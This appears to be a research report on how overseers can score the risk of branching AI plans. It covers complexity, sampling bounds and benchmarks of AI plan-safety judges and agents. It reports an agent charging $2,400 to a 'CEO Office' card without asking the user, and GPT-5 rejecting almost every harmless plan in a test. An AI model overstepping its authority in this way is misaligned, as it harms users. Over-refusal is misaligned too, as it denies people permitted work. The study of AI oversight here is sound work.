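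The same construction shows that the coNP question is as hard as any other problem in coNP. The two-step plan succeeds on every execution exactly when every case satisfies the formula, and testing whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

This plan has no branches, so the difficulty comes entirely from the world in which it runs. An overseer therefore can't make exact checking easy in general by banning branches. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and many plans have a structure that makes them easier to check, such as the independence of the forty disks. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* also mentions early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, for which fast search methods often work.

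Scoring a plan takes more computation if the order of its steps is left open. In the sand-castle example, suppose a plan contains three attempts to dig a moat and two to build the castle, and requires at least two digs before any attempt to build. The agent can do all three digs first, for a success probability of 0.656, or save the third until after the first attempt to build, for 0.672. An overseer who doesn't know which order the agent will choose should use the lower figure. The number of permitted orders can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and each order needs its own probability calculation. Checking that even the worst order reaches a threshold is complete for the class coNP^PP, which combines a search for the worst case with a PP calculation for each case.

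### Loops and knowledge-based programs

A loop lets a short plan run for a very long time. To prove that plans with loops are PSPACE-hard to check, Goldsmith and colleagues use a plan that repeats a single action. Each state of the world is a snapshot of a computer's memory, and the action moves to the next snapshot. The plan reaches its goal exactly when the computer's program ends with the answer "yes". The difficulty again doesn't depend on branches or chance, because the plan only repeats one action and the action's effects aren't random.

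Lang and Zanuttini show why checking a program that branches on what the agent knows reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even when the program has no loops. Their agent tests some of the variables in a formula but not the others. Its goal is to still consider it possible, after the tests, that the formula is true. The program succeeds if, for every result of the tests, some assignment to the untested variables satisfies the formula.

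Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020) show in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* that the complexity of checking a loop-free program drops to coNP if working out what the agent knows after a given history takes only polynomial time.

They also use the computer game Minesweeper to illustrate how compact these programs can be. The player must uncover every square that doesn't hide a mine, using clues about the number of mines nearby. The program keeps clicking any square known to be safe until the game is won. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, an equivalent plan that branched directly on the clues would have to be exponentially long for some families of boards.

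A short program with loops can run for a very long time. Zanuttini and colleagues construct a program that steps through every possible set of states of n facts, using another 3n + 1 facts for bookkeeping. There are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 such sets. For n = 6, that makes 25 facts and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets. Even at a billion sets a second, the program would take almost 600 years to finish. An ordinary plan can't run this long and still stop, because it would return to the same state at the same point in the plan much sooner and then repeat itself forever.

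### Finding a plan is harder than checking one

An overseer starts with a plan that someone else has written. A planner has to search for one, and if the world is partly hidden, the search takes place among belief states. Ten facts give 1,024 states but about 10³⁰⁸ sets of states. Rintanen shows how this affects the difficulty of deciding whether any plan surely succeeds:

| What the agent can observe | Actions with predictable outcomes | Actions with uncertain outcomes |
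|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

These results assume a compact description, several possible starting states and no limit on the size of the plan. If the plan only has to succeed with at least a given probability below 1, and the agent can't observe everything, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every case. However long a plan is, a longer one might raise the probability a little further, so there is no general point at which a planner can safely stop searching.

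Much of this extra difficulty comes from plans too large to write down. When Goldsmith and colleagues allow only small, loop-free plans, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is NP^PP-complete, which corresponds to guessing a plan and then checking its probability of success.

An overseer can usually leave the search to the planner. But some approval rules require the overseer to compare a plan with its alternatives. For example, a rule might require each branch to use the least risky action available. To apply that rule exactly, the overseer has to solve part of the planner's problem. Testing a plan against a fixed limit avoids this.

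### What simulated runs can establish

An overseer who needs only an approximate probability can simulate the plan. Each run starts from a state drawn at random from the initial belief state and follows the plan, drawing every outcome and observation from the model. The overseer then counts the runs that end in harm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of runs that is enough to bring the observed share within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ:

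n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, n is about 18,400. The formula doesn't contain the number of branches, so the same n is enough whether a plan has four executions or 10²⁴.

Each run must also take little computation. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* describes a compact representation that makes it easy to draw the next state, one fact at a time. Goldsmith and colleagues use a different compact representation, a circuit that takes two states and returns the probability of moving from one to the other. The circuit doesn't directly provide a way to draw the next state, and they know of no fast way to convert it into a representation that does.

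Simulation is consistent with the PP result because that result requires the correct answer however close the probability is to the threshold. Suppose one formula with 50 variables is true in exactly half of all cases, and another with 50 variables is true in one more case. Their probabilities differ by about 10⁻¹⁵, and telling them apart by sampling would take on the order of 10³⁰ runs. An overseer rarely needs such precision, because approving and rejecting a plan are about equally reasonable when its risk is that close to the limit.

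Sampling therefore makes the probability question easier in practice than the question about every execution, although in theory the probability question is at least as hard. For plan B, about 92 of 18,400 runs would lose the data, and the estimate would typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of the true 0.5%. This is much more accurate than Hoeffding's guarantee, which also has to cover probabilities near one half. Roughly 1,300 runs would be enough to reduce the margin of error in plan B's average loss to the size of plan B's advantage over plan C.

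But no number of clean runs can show that every execution is safe. If n independent runs all end without harm, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A thousand clean runs give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the probability of harm. That is enough to show that a plan meets a 1% limit, but a 0.1% limit needs about 3,000 clean runs. With a bound of 0.3%, a harm with a loss of 100 adds at most 0.3 to the average loss, while one with a loss of a million could add as much as 3,000.

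Rare branches are also easy to miss. An overseer needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-200 branch at least once, and about three million runs for a one-in-a-million branch.

Random simulation can miss dangerous branches. A plan might delete an archive only if a file's name contains a particular string of twenty letters. Randomly generated file names would almost never trigger that branch, but an overseer who read the plan could see it immediately and start a simulation from there. Any error in the model's probabilities also affects the simulation's results.

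### Bounds from a partly examined plan

An overseer can also work through the execution tree exactly and stop before the end. If the examined executions include harmful ones with a combined probability H, and the unexamined executions have a combined probability U, then

H ≤ P(harm) ≤ H + U

Suppose the overseer has examined executions that make up 95% of the probability, and found harm with a total probability of 0.2%. The true probability of harm lies between 0.2%, if the remaining executions are all harmless, and 5.2%, if they are all harmful. The plan therefore meets a 6% limit and fails a 0.1% limit, but a 1% limit remains undecided. If no more harm turns up, the overseer could settle the 1% case by continuing until the unexamined executions make up no more than 0.8% of the probability.

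If the model is right, these bounds are certain to hold, unlike those from sampling. An unfinished search by RAO* can treat the unexamined part as harmless, which gives only the lower bound, while Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm gives the upper bound.

The same method gives bounds on the average loss if the largest possible loss is known. Suppose the overseer examines plan B's most probable executions first. The two most probable are the correct reports, which make up 97.7% of the probability and add 0.095 to the average loss. Since the largest possible loss is 100, the other 2.3% could add between 0 and 2.3, so the average is between 0.095 and 2.395. This doesn't show whether plan B is better than plan C, whose loss is 1. Examining the next execution, in which the check misses a real backup, narrows the range to between 0.113 and 0.613. The overseer can now prefer plan B without examining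 the last execution, because plan B's average loss must be below 1.

That last execution is the only one that loses the data. Examining likely executions first works well for averages, but it can leave the worst outcome until last. An overseer who wants the worst-case score should start with the actions that could do the most damage and work out which executions lead to them.

An overseer can also combine exact checking with simulation. In the example with 5% of the probability unexamined, suppose about 300 runs inside that part all end without harm. With 95% confidence, the probability of harm within that part is at most 1%, so the total probability of harm is at most 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0025. This saves work only if the overseer can start the runs inside the unexamined part. If runs must start at the beginning of the plan, only about one in twenty will reach that part, so the overseer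 will need about 6,000 runs.

### Plans with few branches

A planner can make checking easier by limiting the number of branch points. Meuleau and Smith distinguish a limit on the whole plan from a limit on each path through it. In one of their test problems, a robot in a maze can make eight different observations. A plan with three branch points in total has at most 22 separate paths from start to finish, while a plan that allows three on each path can have 512.

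The difference matters most to an overseer who sets a risk limit for every branch. To estimate each path's risk to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, the overseer would need about 750,000 runs for 22 paths and 25 million for 512, assuming each simulation can start from the right belief state for its path. In either case, 18,400 runs would be enough to estimate the whole plan's risk.

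Even one branch point can greatly improve a plan. In Meuleau and Smith's version of the Tiger problem, the reward is 6 for opening the right door, −10 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which is right 85% of the time. With two steps and no branches, the best plan is to listen twice, for a total of −2, because the agent can't act on what it hears. With one branch point, it can listen once and then open the door that seems safe, for an average of −1 + 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.6.

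However, limiting branches makes planning harder. *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) studies plans with at most k branch points on each path, where k is fixed in advance. If the agent can observe the full state, deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, compared with EXP-complete when branches are unlimited. With few branches, the planner has to find a single sequence of actions that works for many states at once, instead of finding the best action for each state separately.

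Bonet also considers plans of at most polynomial length. With k branch points, the problem is then at or below level 2k + 4 of the polynomial hierarchy. Each extra branch point raises this upper bound by two levels because it adds another "for every observation, there is a way to continue" condition to the question.

Sometimes a planner can avoid branches without losing anything. Bonet's example is the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which each guess receives an answer showing how close it is to a secret code. With three positions and three colours, a fixed list of three guesses always gives enough information to identify the code. To check this, an overseer only has to confirm that each of the 27 possible codes produces a different set of answers.

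A planner that can't include every useful branch has to choose among them. *Handling Contingency Selection Using Goal Values* (Onder and Pollack, 1997) starts with a plan that has no branches and repeatedly adds a branch for the failure with the highest expected disutility, which is the probability of the failure multiplied by the value of the goals that depend on avoiding it.

In one example, an agent processes and paints factory parts, 30% of which are flawed. Processing a part correctly is worth 100, and painting it is worth 560. The initial plan ships every part, so it processes the flawed ones incorrectly, for an expected disutility of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Painting fails 5% of the time, for an expected disutility of 0.05 × 560 = 28. Because 30 is greater than 28, the planner deals with the flawed parts first, adding an inspection so that the agent can reject parts that seem flawed. If painting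 were worth more than 600, the planner would deal with painting failures first.

In a test with three possible failures, planning took more than 50,000 times as long with three added branches as with none. Almost none of that time went into choosing which failure to handle, so an overseer could ask for the same figures for every failure the plan leaves out without adding much computation. But Onder and Pollack assume that all failures are equally hard to recover from while the plan runs. An overseer should give more weight to failures the agent can't undo, such as deleting data that has no backup.

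If a plan omits a branch, the agent will still meet the situation that branch was meant to handle, and will continue with the rest of the plan. If the disk planner has to free the disk without using branch points, it can only choose plan A, which is easier to read than plan B but twenty times as likely to lose the data.

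## How well do AI systems judge a complete plan before it runs?

An overseer needs a probabilistic model of the world to score a plan exactly, but nobody has written one for most tasks that household robots and software agents do. The overseer can instead show the complete plan to an AI model and ask whether carrying it out would be safe. Researchers have tested this on plans that are fixed sequences of steps, so how far the results apply to conditional plans depends on what each test counts as unsafe.

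### Judging plans that another model wrote

*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that plans to turn on a stove burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe in a picture of the kitchen taken beforehand, but together they could start a fire. PlanGuard is a small detector that takes the picture, the user's instruction and the whole plan, labels the plan "safe" or "unsafe", and gives a reason.

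MSP-Safe, the dataset used to train and test it, covers 28 kinds of scene and 12 kinds of hazard. Most tasks come in pairs: an ordinary task and a risky version that differs only in the instruction or in one feature of the scene. Six AI planners wrote plans for these tasks. Three AI models then judged each plan, and their majority verdict became its label. Three experts relabelled a random 1% of the training plans without seeing the verdicts, and the models' majority verdict matched the experts' labels 96% of the time. The experts also reviewed every candidate for the test set and removed those with wrong or unresolved labels. The final dataset has 13,692 plans for training and 1,992 for testing, with the test plans split evenly between safe and unsafe.

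The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. The middle columns cover scenes, hazards and a planner that did not appear in the training data.

| Detector | Familiar categories | New scenes | New hazards | New planner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, 2 billion parameters | 89.6 | 87.6 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| PlanGuard, 0.8 billion parameters | 84.8 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
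| Qwen3.5-Plus | 83.0 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| EMBGuard | 60.2 | 55.9 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 63.0 | 55.2 | 57.0 |

Chen, Miao and colleagues also report F1 scores, which together with these figures show how often the detectors missed unsafe plans and rejected safe ones. The larger PlanGuard caught about 87% of unsafe plans and rejected about 13% of safe ones, or 18% when the hazards were new. In the familiar categories, GPT-5.5 rejected 8% of safe plans but missed 30% of unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4, which is designed to spot harmful text and images, missed 84% of unsafe plans. EMBGuard judges one step at a time, and a plan was rejected if any step was judged unsafe. It caught 91% of unsafe plans but also rejected 70% of safe ones.

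PlanGuard was trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels, while the general-purpose models were given only a prompt. Some of its lead may therefore come from learning this dataset's standard for "unsafe". The smaller version's accuracy was 57.5% before training and 79.4% after training on the labels alone. Further training with a larger model as teacher added about three percentage points.

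A separate test used 50 tasks, each with one safe plan and one unsafe plan whose steps all look harmless on their own, as in the napkin example. The larger PlanGuard was right 56% of the time when it judged each step separately and 67% when it judged the whole plan. When judging whole plans, it caught 44 of the 50 unsafe ones but also rejected 27 of the 50 safe ones. Reading the whole plan helped it find dangerous combinations, but it often mistook harmless combinations for dangerous ones.

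Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for software agents in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*. Their Pre-Exec Bench contains 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Open-weight language models wrote ordinary plans and then inserted risks into them, such as a leak of private data or an action the user had not authorised. Three human reviewers had to agree that each pair of plans was plausible and that the risk was correctly inserted. The team also trained its own guard model, Safiron, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

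| Model | Correct verdicts | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 97.8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 5% |

A model that called every plan harmless would be right 59.9% of the time. None of the general-purpose models did much better than that, and GPT-5 did much worse. It caught nearly every risky plan because it rejected nearly every plan. Newer models may behave differently, but an overseer should still ask how often a model rejects harmless plans as well as how often it misses risky ones, since a 99% catch rate means little on its own.

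Safiron's result also calls for some caution, because its training data came from a similar process of inserting risks into ordinary plans and it may have learned to recognise signs of the insertion. Huang and colleagues also filtered the training data using reviewers' decisions from the construction of the benchmark, though an early version trained without any filter was still right 93.9% of the time. In another test, two people edited plans by hand to make them harmful. With a component that standardises the format of plans, Safiron was right more than 90% of the time on 100 plans from each of two multi-agent systems. So it can recognise some risks that no model inserted, but 200 plans is a small sample.

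### Writing safe plans and acting safely

A model that can recognise a dangerous action may still write a plan that contains one. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in simulated homes. Models judged 1,000 single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot. They also wrote complete plans for 243 household tasks, in scenes with an average of 12 possible hazards. A simulator then ran each plan and recorded any hazard that arose during the task or remained afterwards.

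The models first wrote plans using ordinary examples, then using examples of safe planning and written guidelines. In the final condition, they also had to review and revise their own plan before it ran.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Hazard-free plans, ordinary examples | With safe examples and guidelines | With self-review added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 37.5% | 79.4% | 84.8% |
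| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 30.0% | 60.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 31.3% | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 28.0% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 56.8% | 60.5% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply safety knowledge over a long series of actions. Some of the drop could come from the number of hazards. If a model independently avoided each of 12 hazards with probability 0.974, it would avoid them all 73% of the time, close to GPT-5-mini's 70% with self-review. But the same calculation gives 5% for GPT-4.1, far below its actual 60.5%, so writing a safe plan must involve more than checking each action.

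Self-review is the part of CAPSafe closest to an overseer's task, because the model looks for hazards in a finished plan. It made plans safer for all five models in the table, though hardly at all for Qwen3-32B. It also made them less likely to succeed. GPT-5-mini completed 79.8% of tasks without the review and 60.9% with it, and the share of tasks it completed safely fell from 53.1% to 48.1%. An overseer who sends a plan back for revision should therefore check that the new plan still completes the task.

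*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 570 computer tasks with simulated tools. The agents chose actions as they went, seeing the result of each one, rather than submitting a plan for approval. Another AI model judged the complete record afterwards. It agreed with two human annotators on 202 of the 210 records where the annotators agreed with each other.

In one task, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time". The agent finds three groups of product leads and three saved cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a group of four people and charged $2,400 to a card labelled "CEO Office". Gemini 3 Pro collected the same information but asked the user which group and card to use before booking.

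On tasks with this kind of ambiguity, the agents acted safely only 7% of the time on average, and the best agent, GPT-5.1, did so 26% of the time. The agents scored 39% against direct attempts to override their instructions and 27% against malicious instructions hidden in files or tool results. They averaged 31% on tasks where the situation could change between a check and the action that relied on it, as when someone removes a backup after the agent has found it.

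Individual scores may be unstable. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted safely in 94% of the tasks with direct attacks and 6% of the ambiguous tasks. When Chen, Hu and colleagues reran ten tasks of each kind for a side experiment, it scored 20% on the direct attacks and 60% on the ambiguous tasks. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the selected tasks may have been unusual, but the gaps are large. The team reached the model through an outside service and could not confirm its exact version.

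### What "unsafe" means in these tests

In MSP-Safe, a plan is a list of subtasks that a planner wrote after seeing one picture of the starting scene. No subtask depends on what the robot observes later. A plan counts as unsafe if carrying it out would introduce a physical risk, immediately or later. Chen, Miao and colleagues don't specify how likely the harm must be.

In practice, the label depends on which risks at least two of the three judging models treat as serious enough to mention. It can't require harm to be more likely than not, since napkins beside a lit burner may well not catch fire. It also can't count every possible accident, since almost any kitchen plan could end in one and 5,632 of the training plans are labeled safe. A two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. The experts also removed unresolved cases, which may have taken out many plans whose safety depends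 on circumstances, the ones that matter most here.

Huang and colleagues mention "branching trajectories" in their abstract, but each plan in Pre-Exec Bench is a single sequence of actions, and the "branch" is a risky detour that a model inserted. A plan counts as risky if carrying it out would violate a safety policy, again with no stated rule for harm that happens only sometimes. For some of the benchmark's eight risk types, the harm is conditional by definition. A plan that is open to attack does harm only if someone attacks, and the harm from poor record-keeping depends on someone later needing the records. The label is precautionary in these cases, because such plans count as risky however unlikely the attack or the need for records is.

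In CAPSafe, each plan has exactly one execution, because the model receives a full and accurate description of the home and every action has a fixed effect. A plan's worst, average and most likely outcomes are therefore the same, so scoring it does not require choosing among them. Farag and colleagues found in early trials that letting models replan after each action made no significant difference, probably because there was nothing new to observe. The definition of a hazard still leaves some uncertainty about harm, since serving food on a dirty plate counts as a hazard whether or not anyone falls ill.

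The agents in LPS-Bench respond to observations, but nobody writes down their possible branches, and the judge sees only the branch that ran. Under the benchmark's explicit rule for ambiguous tasks, an agent fails if it acts on an unconfirmed guess where money or safety is at stake, even if the guess turns out to be right. Plan A is unsafe under this rule because the agent assumes that a backup exists. Plan B is harder to classify because the agent does check, but the rule doesn't specify how reliable a check has to be.

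### From a fixed plan to a branching one

An overseer needs a rule for uncertain harm even when a plan is fixed. Plan A has no branches and loses the data 10% of the time, so an overseer could reasonably call it safe or unsafe. The table labels four of the disk plans under four possible rules. In Plan D, the agent deletes the data even if the check times out.

| Plan | Unsafe if harm is possible | Unsafe if harm is more likely than not | Unsafe if whole-plan risk exceeds 1% | Unsafe if any branch risk exceeds 1% |
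|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| B | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| C | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| D | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

No two rules give the same set of labels, so a detector that had learned one rule perfectly would misjudge at least one plan under any other. If a detector is 87% or 95% accurate on labels whose rule is unstated, an overseer can't tell from that figure how often it would enforce the limit they have in mind.

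An overseer could split a conditional plan into its paths and submit each one as a fixed plan. Each path must include the observations that lead to it, because "delete the data" and "delete the data after a timeout" carry different risks. Including those observations is difficult with a detector like PlanGuard, which judges the whole plan from a picture of the starting scene. If a robot's plan branches on what is inside a closed cupboard, no picture of the contents exists yet.

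False alarms would also add up. The computer-use plans that Foerster and colleagues studied had about 40 branches on average. If all 40 were safe and the detector wrongly rejected each with an independent probability of 13%, it would reject at least one branch in almost every plan. At Safiron's rate of about 7%, it would do so in 94% of plans. Errors on branches that share most of their steps would probably be correlated, which would reduce these figures. With independent errors, keeping false alarms below 5% for the whole plan would require a rate of about 0.13% per branch.

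Weighting the verdicts by the probability of each branch doesn't give the risk of harm either. If a detector labelled plan B's deletion branch unsafe, the weighted result would be 88.7%, although the chance of losing the data is 0.5%. PlanGuard assigns a probability to each verdict, and its training procedure uses these probabilities to select the examples that need more work. They measure the detector's confidence in the label "unsafe" rather than the chance of a fire, so a detector could assign the label a probability of 99% for a plan with a 1% risk.

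A verdict can still be useful evidence. Suppose 1% of the plans an overseer receives are unsafe by the MSP-Safe standard, and the larger PlanGuard performs as it did in the test. Of 10,000 plans, it would catch 87 of the 100 unsafe ones but also reject about 1,300 safe ones, so only about 6% of its rejections would be correct. About 0.15% of the plans it passed would be unsafe. PlanGuard would therefore work well as a first filter if someone reviewed the plans it rejected. A test set that is half unsafe makes its rejections look far more reliable than they would be here.

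Such detectors can also flag hazards that nobody put into a formal model. A model checker can calculate the probability of a fire only if someone has specified that napkins burn. If a detector's explanation for rejecting a plan is that napkins burn, the overseer can add the missing outcome to the execution tree and score the plan again. This use depends more on the explanation than on the verdict, and the explanation is less reliable. Safiron identified the correct type of risk for only 65% of the risky plans it detected.

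### A test set for branching plans

A test that fits the overseer's task would use written plans with explicit branches and calculate the labels instead of asking judges. CAPSafe's simulator would be a good starting point, since it already tracks facts such as whether food has expired. The designers would need to hide some of these facts from the agent, add sensing actions that sometimes return wrong results, and simulate every possible execution.

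Suppose a carton of milk has a 10% chance of being expired. The agent smells it, serves it if it smells fresh, and otherwise opens a new carton known to be good. The smell test misses 9% of expired milk and wrongly rejects 5% of fresh milk. The chance of serving expired milk is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9%. The milk smells fresh 86.4% of the time, and when it does, the chance that it is expired is 0.009 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.04%. The plan therefore meets a 1% limit on the whole plan but narrowly fails a 1% limit applied to each branch separately. Both labels can be calculated from the numbers, so no case would have to be discarded because reviewers disagreed about it.

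MSP-Safe's method of changing one thing at a time would work well here. If the chance that the milk has expired falls to 5%, the plan meets both limits although its text hasn't changed. If the agent smells the milk but serves it whatever the result, the risk goes back to 10%, and this case would show whether a detector rates a plan as safer because of a check that makes no difference. Other pairs could have the same whole-plan risk but spread it differently, like plans B and D, or could let an outsider control one of the observations.

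The test should ask for the probability of harm, the most dangerous branch, and a verdict under a stated limit. Squared error would be a poor way to grade the probabilities. An estimate of 5% for a 0.5% risk would be ten times too high, but its squared error would be only about 0.002. It would be more informative to check whether the estimates lead to the right decision under limits of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

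Some of the cases should give the AI judge all the probabilities, and others should leave it to work out what could go wrong. When the probabilities are given, a model checker can calculate the risk, so an AI judge adds little. The judge is useful to an overseer mainly when the simulator contains a hazard that the description doesn't mention, or a sensor whose error rate the judge has to estimate. Most of the plans should be safe, as in ordinary use, and some of the dangerous branches should be rare and come late in a long plan.

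To test average loss or CVaR, the designers would also need a loss for every hazard. CAPSafe has severity scores from 1 to 10, which are averages of ratings by two AI models. In a check on 30 pairs of hazards, people agreed with the scores about which was worse 93% of the time. That supports the order of the hazards but doesn't show how much worse one hazard is than another. Calculating an average loss requires that information, such as how many dirty plates are as bad as one kitchen fire.

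## What has been measured when plans must cope with unknown observations?

Detectors such as PlanGuard judge plans that have no branches. Five studies from October and November 2026 tested agents that could change their next steps based on what they observed along the way. In most of these studies, a main measure was whether the agents reached their goals, which is only indirect evidence of how risky their plans were.

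### How an average prediction hides a fall

In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that plan with a learned world model. The model predicts the next camera image, in compressed numerical form, from the current image and an action. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal.

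Suppose an agent can reach its goal by crossing a patch of ice, but falls through half the time. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the two outcomes, somewhere between having crossed and having fallen. That average never happens, and it doesn't look like a fall. When Chowdhury and colleagues ran a classifier on the model's predictions for recordings in which the agent was about to fall, the classifier labelled the predictions "not fallen".

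Considering more plans doesn't solve the problem. If a model makes the same average prediction for a world with dangerous ice and a world with safe ice, a planner that is given only that prediction has to choose the same way in both, so it will do badly in at least one. In an experiment, giving such a planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success rate on the ice task by 10 percentage points and made almost no difference on three other tasks.

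The researchers' own planner, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), uses the same model but draws eight possible futures for each plan, so some can include a fall. A small extra network learned from 5,000 new recordings how widely real outcomes scatter around the model's prediction. The recordings had to be new because a model can memorise its training data and then make smaller errors on it.

CoLaP also scores each future by the time the agent needs to reach the goal. Distance would be misleading, because an agent that has fallen through the ice may be close to the goal and never get there. The measure of time has to be asymmetric, because falling takes one step, and if climbing out counted as equally quick, a fall would put the agent at most one step further from the goal. CoLaP's measure treats consecutive images in the recordings as at most one step apart, and otherwise makes the times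 between images as long as possible, up to a ceiling. No recording shows an agent climbing out, so the time from a fall to the goal rises to the ceiling without anyone labeling the falls. For the same reason, the measure would treat a state as permanent if agents could leave it but never did in the recordings.

Finally, a candidate plan may branch between a main plan and an alternative. After one or two steps, CoLaP divides the eight futures into two groups by what the agent would see at that point, and each group continues with whichever plan gives it the lower total time. Futures that the agent can't tell apart must continue with the same plan.

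### The ice and the locked door

Chowdhury and colleagues work through two examples in which an episode lasts 50 steps of five actions each. The direct route across the ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls in and loses the whole episode, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps. The detour around the ice is better because it takes 20 steps.

In the other example, two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, and one is locked at random. An agent that tries the locked door needs 8 more steps to use the other one, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. A switch on a 2-step detour shows which door is locked. Checking the switch first always takes 12 steps in total, so the agent should do that.

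The switch is worth visiting only because of the rule about shared continuations. Without that rule, the planner could send the agent straight to the open door in every sampled future, taking 10 steps on average. No real agent could do this without first seeing the switch.

The observation also has to come early enough to act on. If the agent learns that the ice is thin only by falling through it, a branching plan has no advantage over a fixed one.

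### Success on nine tasks

The table shows how often each planner reached the goal over 200 simulated episodes per task. In the seven tasks with a hazard, a typical crossing fails half the time, and a failed crossing puts the goal out of reach. The planner in the CVaR column averaged the worst two of its eight sampled futures and did not branch.

| Task | Model's original planner | One predicted future, scored by time | CVaR | CoLaP |
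|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 75.0% | 77.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0% | 57.5% | 79.0% | 83.5% |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Locked door | 0% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Robot arm, narrow danger zone | 60.5% | 67.5% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| Robot arm, wide danger zone | 57.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | 90.5% |
| Pushed block can fall into a pit | 37.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
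| Pusher can fall into a pit | 46.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 50.5% |
| Carried cube can slip into a hole | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Average | 45.4% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 66.8% |

CoLaP was best or tied for best on the first six tasks. On the last three, policies that learned directly from recordings did better. CoLaP's low scores with the block and the cube have little to do with risk. Even with the hazard switched off, the planner with one predicted future moved the block to its goal only 19.5% of the time and never succeeded with the cube.

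To see what each component adds, the researchers removed them one at a time on the four tasks that the planner could solve almost perfectly without a hazard:

| Version | Average success on four tasks |
|---|---|
| All three components | 91.4% |
| Without branching | 88.9% |
| Without sampled futures | 70.1% |
| Without the asymmetric time-to-goal | 63.4% |
| Without all three | 55.4% |

The smaller comparison is probably a better guide to the benefit of branching than the nine-task results, which seem to show a larger benefit. In the nine-task results, a planner with sampled futures and no branching averages 60.0%, 6.8 points below CoLaP. On the task with the wide danger zone, this planner succeeds 66.5% of the time in the nine-task results and 89.5% in the smaller comparison. Both sets of results are supposed to use eight futures, but on all four shared tasks the planner's figures in the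 nine-task results exactly match the paper's separate results for 32 futures.

Branching adds little on those four tasks because the fall comes without warning, so no observation could change the best plan. It matters much more at the locked door. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator, branching raised success there from 59% to 87%. The agent visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes with branching and never without it.

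### What scoring by the average leaves untested

Chowdhury and colleagues write that CoLaP "needs no extra risk parameter", because the average already weights each irreversible outcome by how often it happens. But the length of the episode acts much like one. A fall through the ice counts as 50 steps because the episode ends at step 50, so an agent that minimises average time should cross whenever the chance of falling is below 25%. If an episode lasted 210 steps, the threshold would be 5%, and neither threshold depends on how bad it is to fall.

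The worked examples can't distinguish scoring plans by average time from scoring them by worst-case time, because both rules choose the same plans. At worst, crossing the ice takes 50 steps compared with 20 for the detour, and guessing a door takes 18 compared with 12 for checking. The rules would disagree if the chance of falling were 10%, because crossing would take 14 steps on average but still 50 at worst. The lowest hazard probability in the experiments was 25%, in a test of robustness to a changed hazard, and the planner had learned from recordings in which it was 50%.

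Rare disasters would also be easy to miss. If a plan leads to disaster once in 200 times, as plan B does, about 96% of batches of eight futures will contain no disaster. Half of the training sequences for CoLaP's extra network came from moments when a hazard was close, which the researchers found from the simulator's record of positions. Doing the same outside a simulator would require someone to know where the hazards are.

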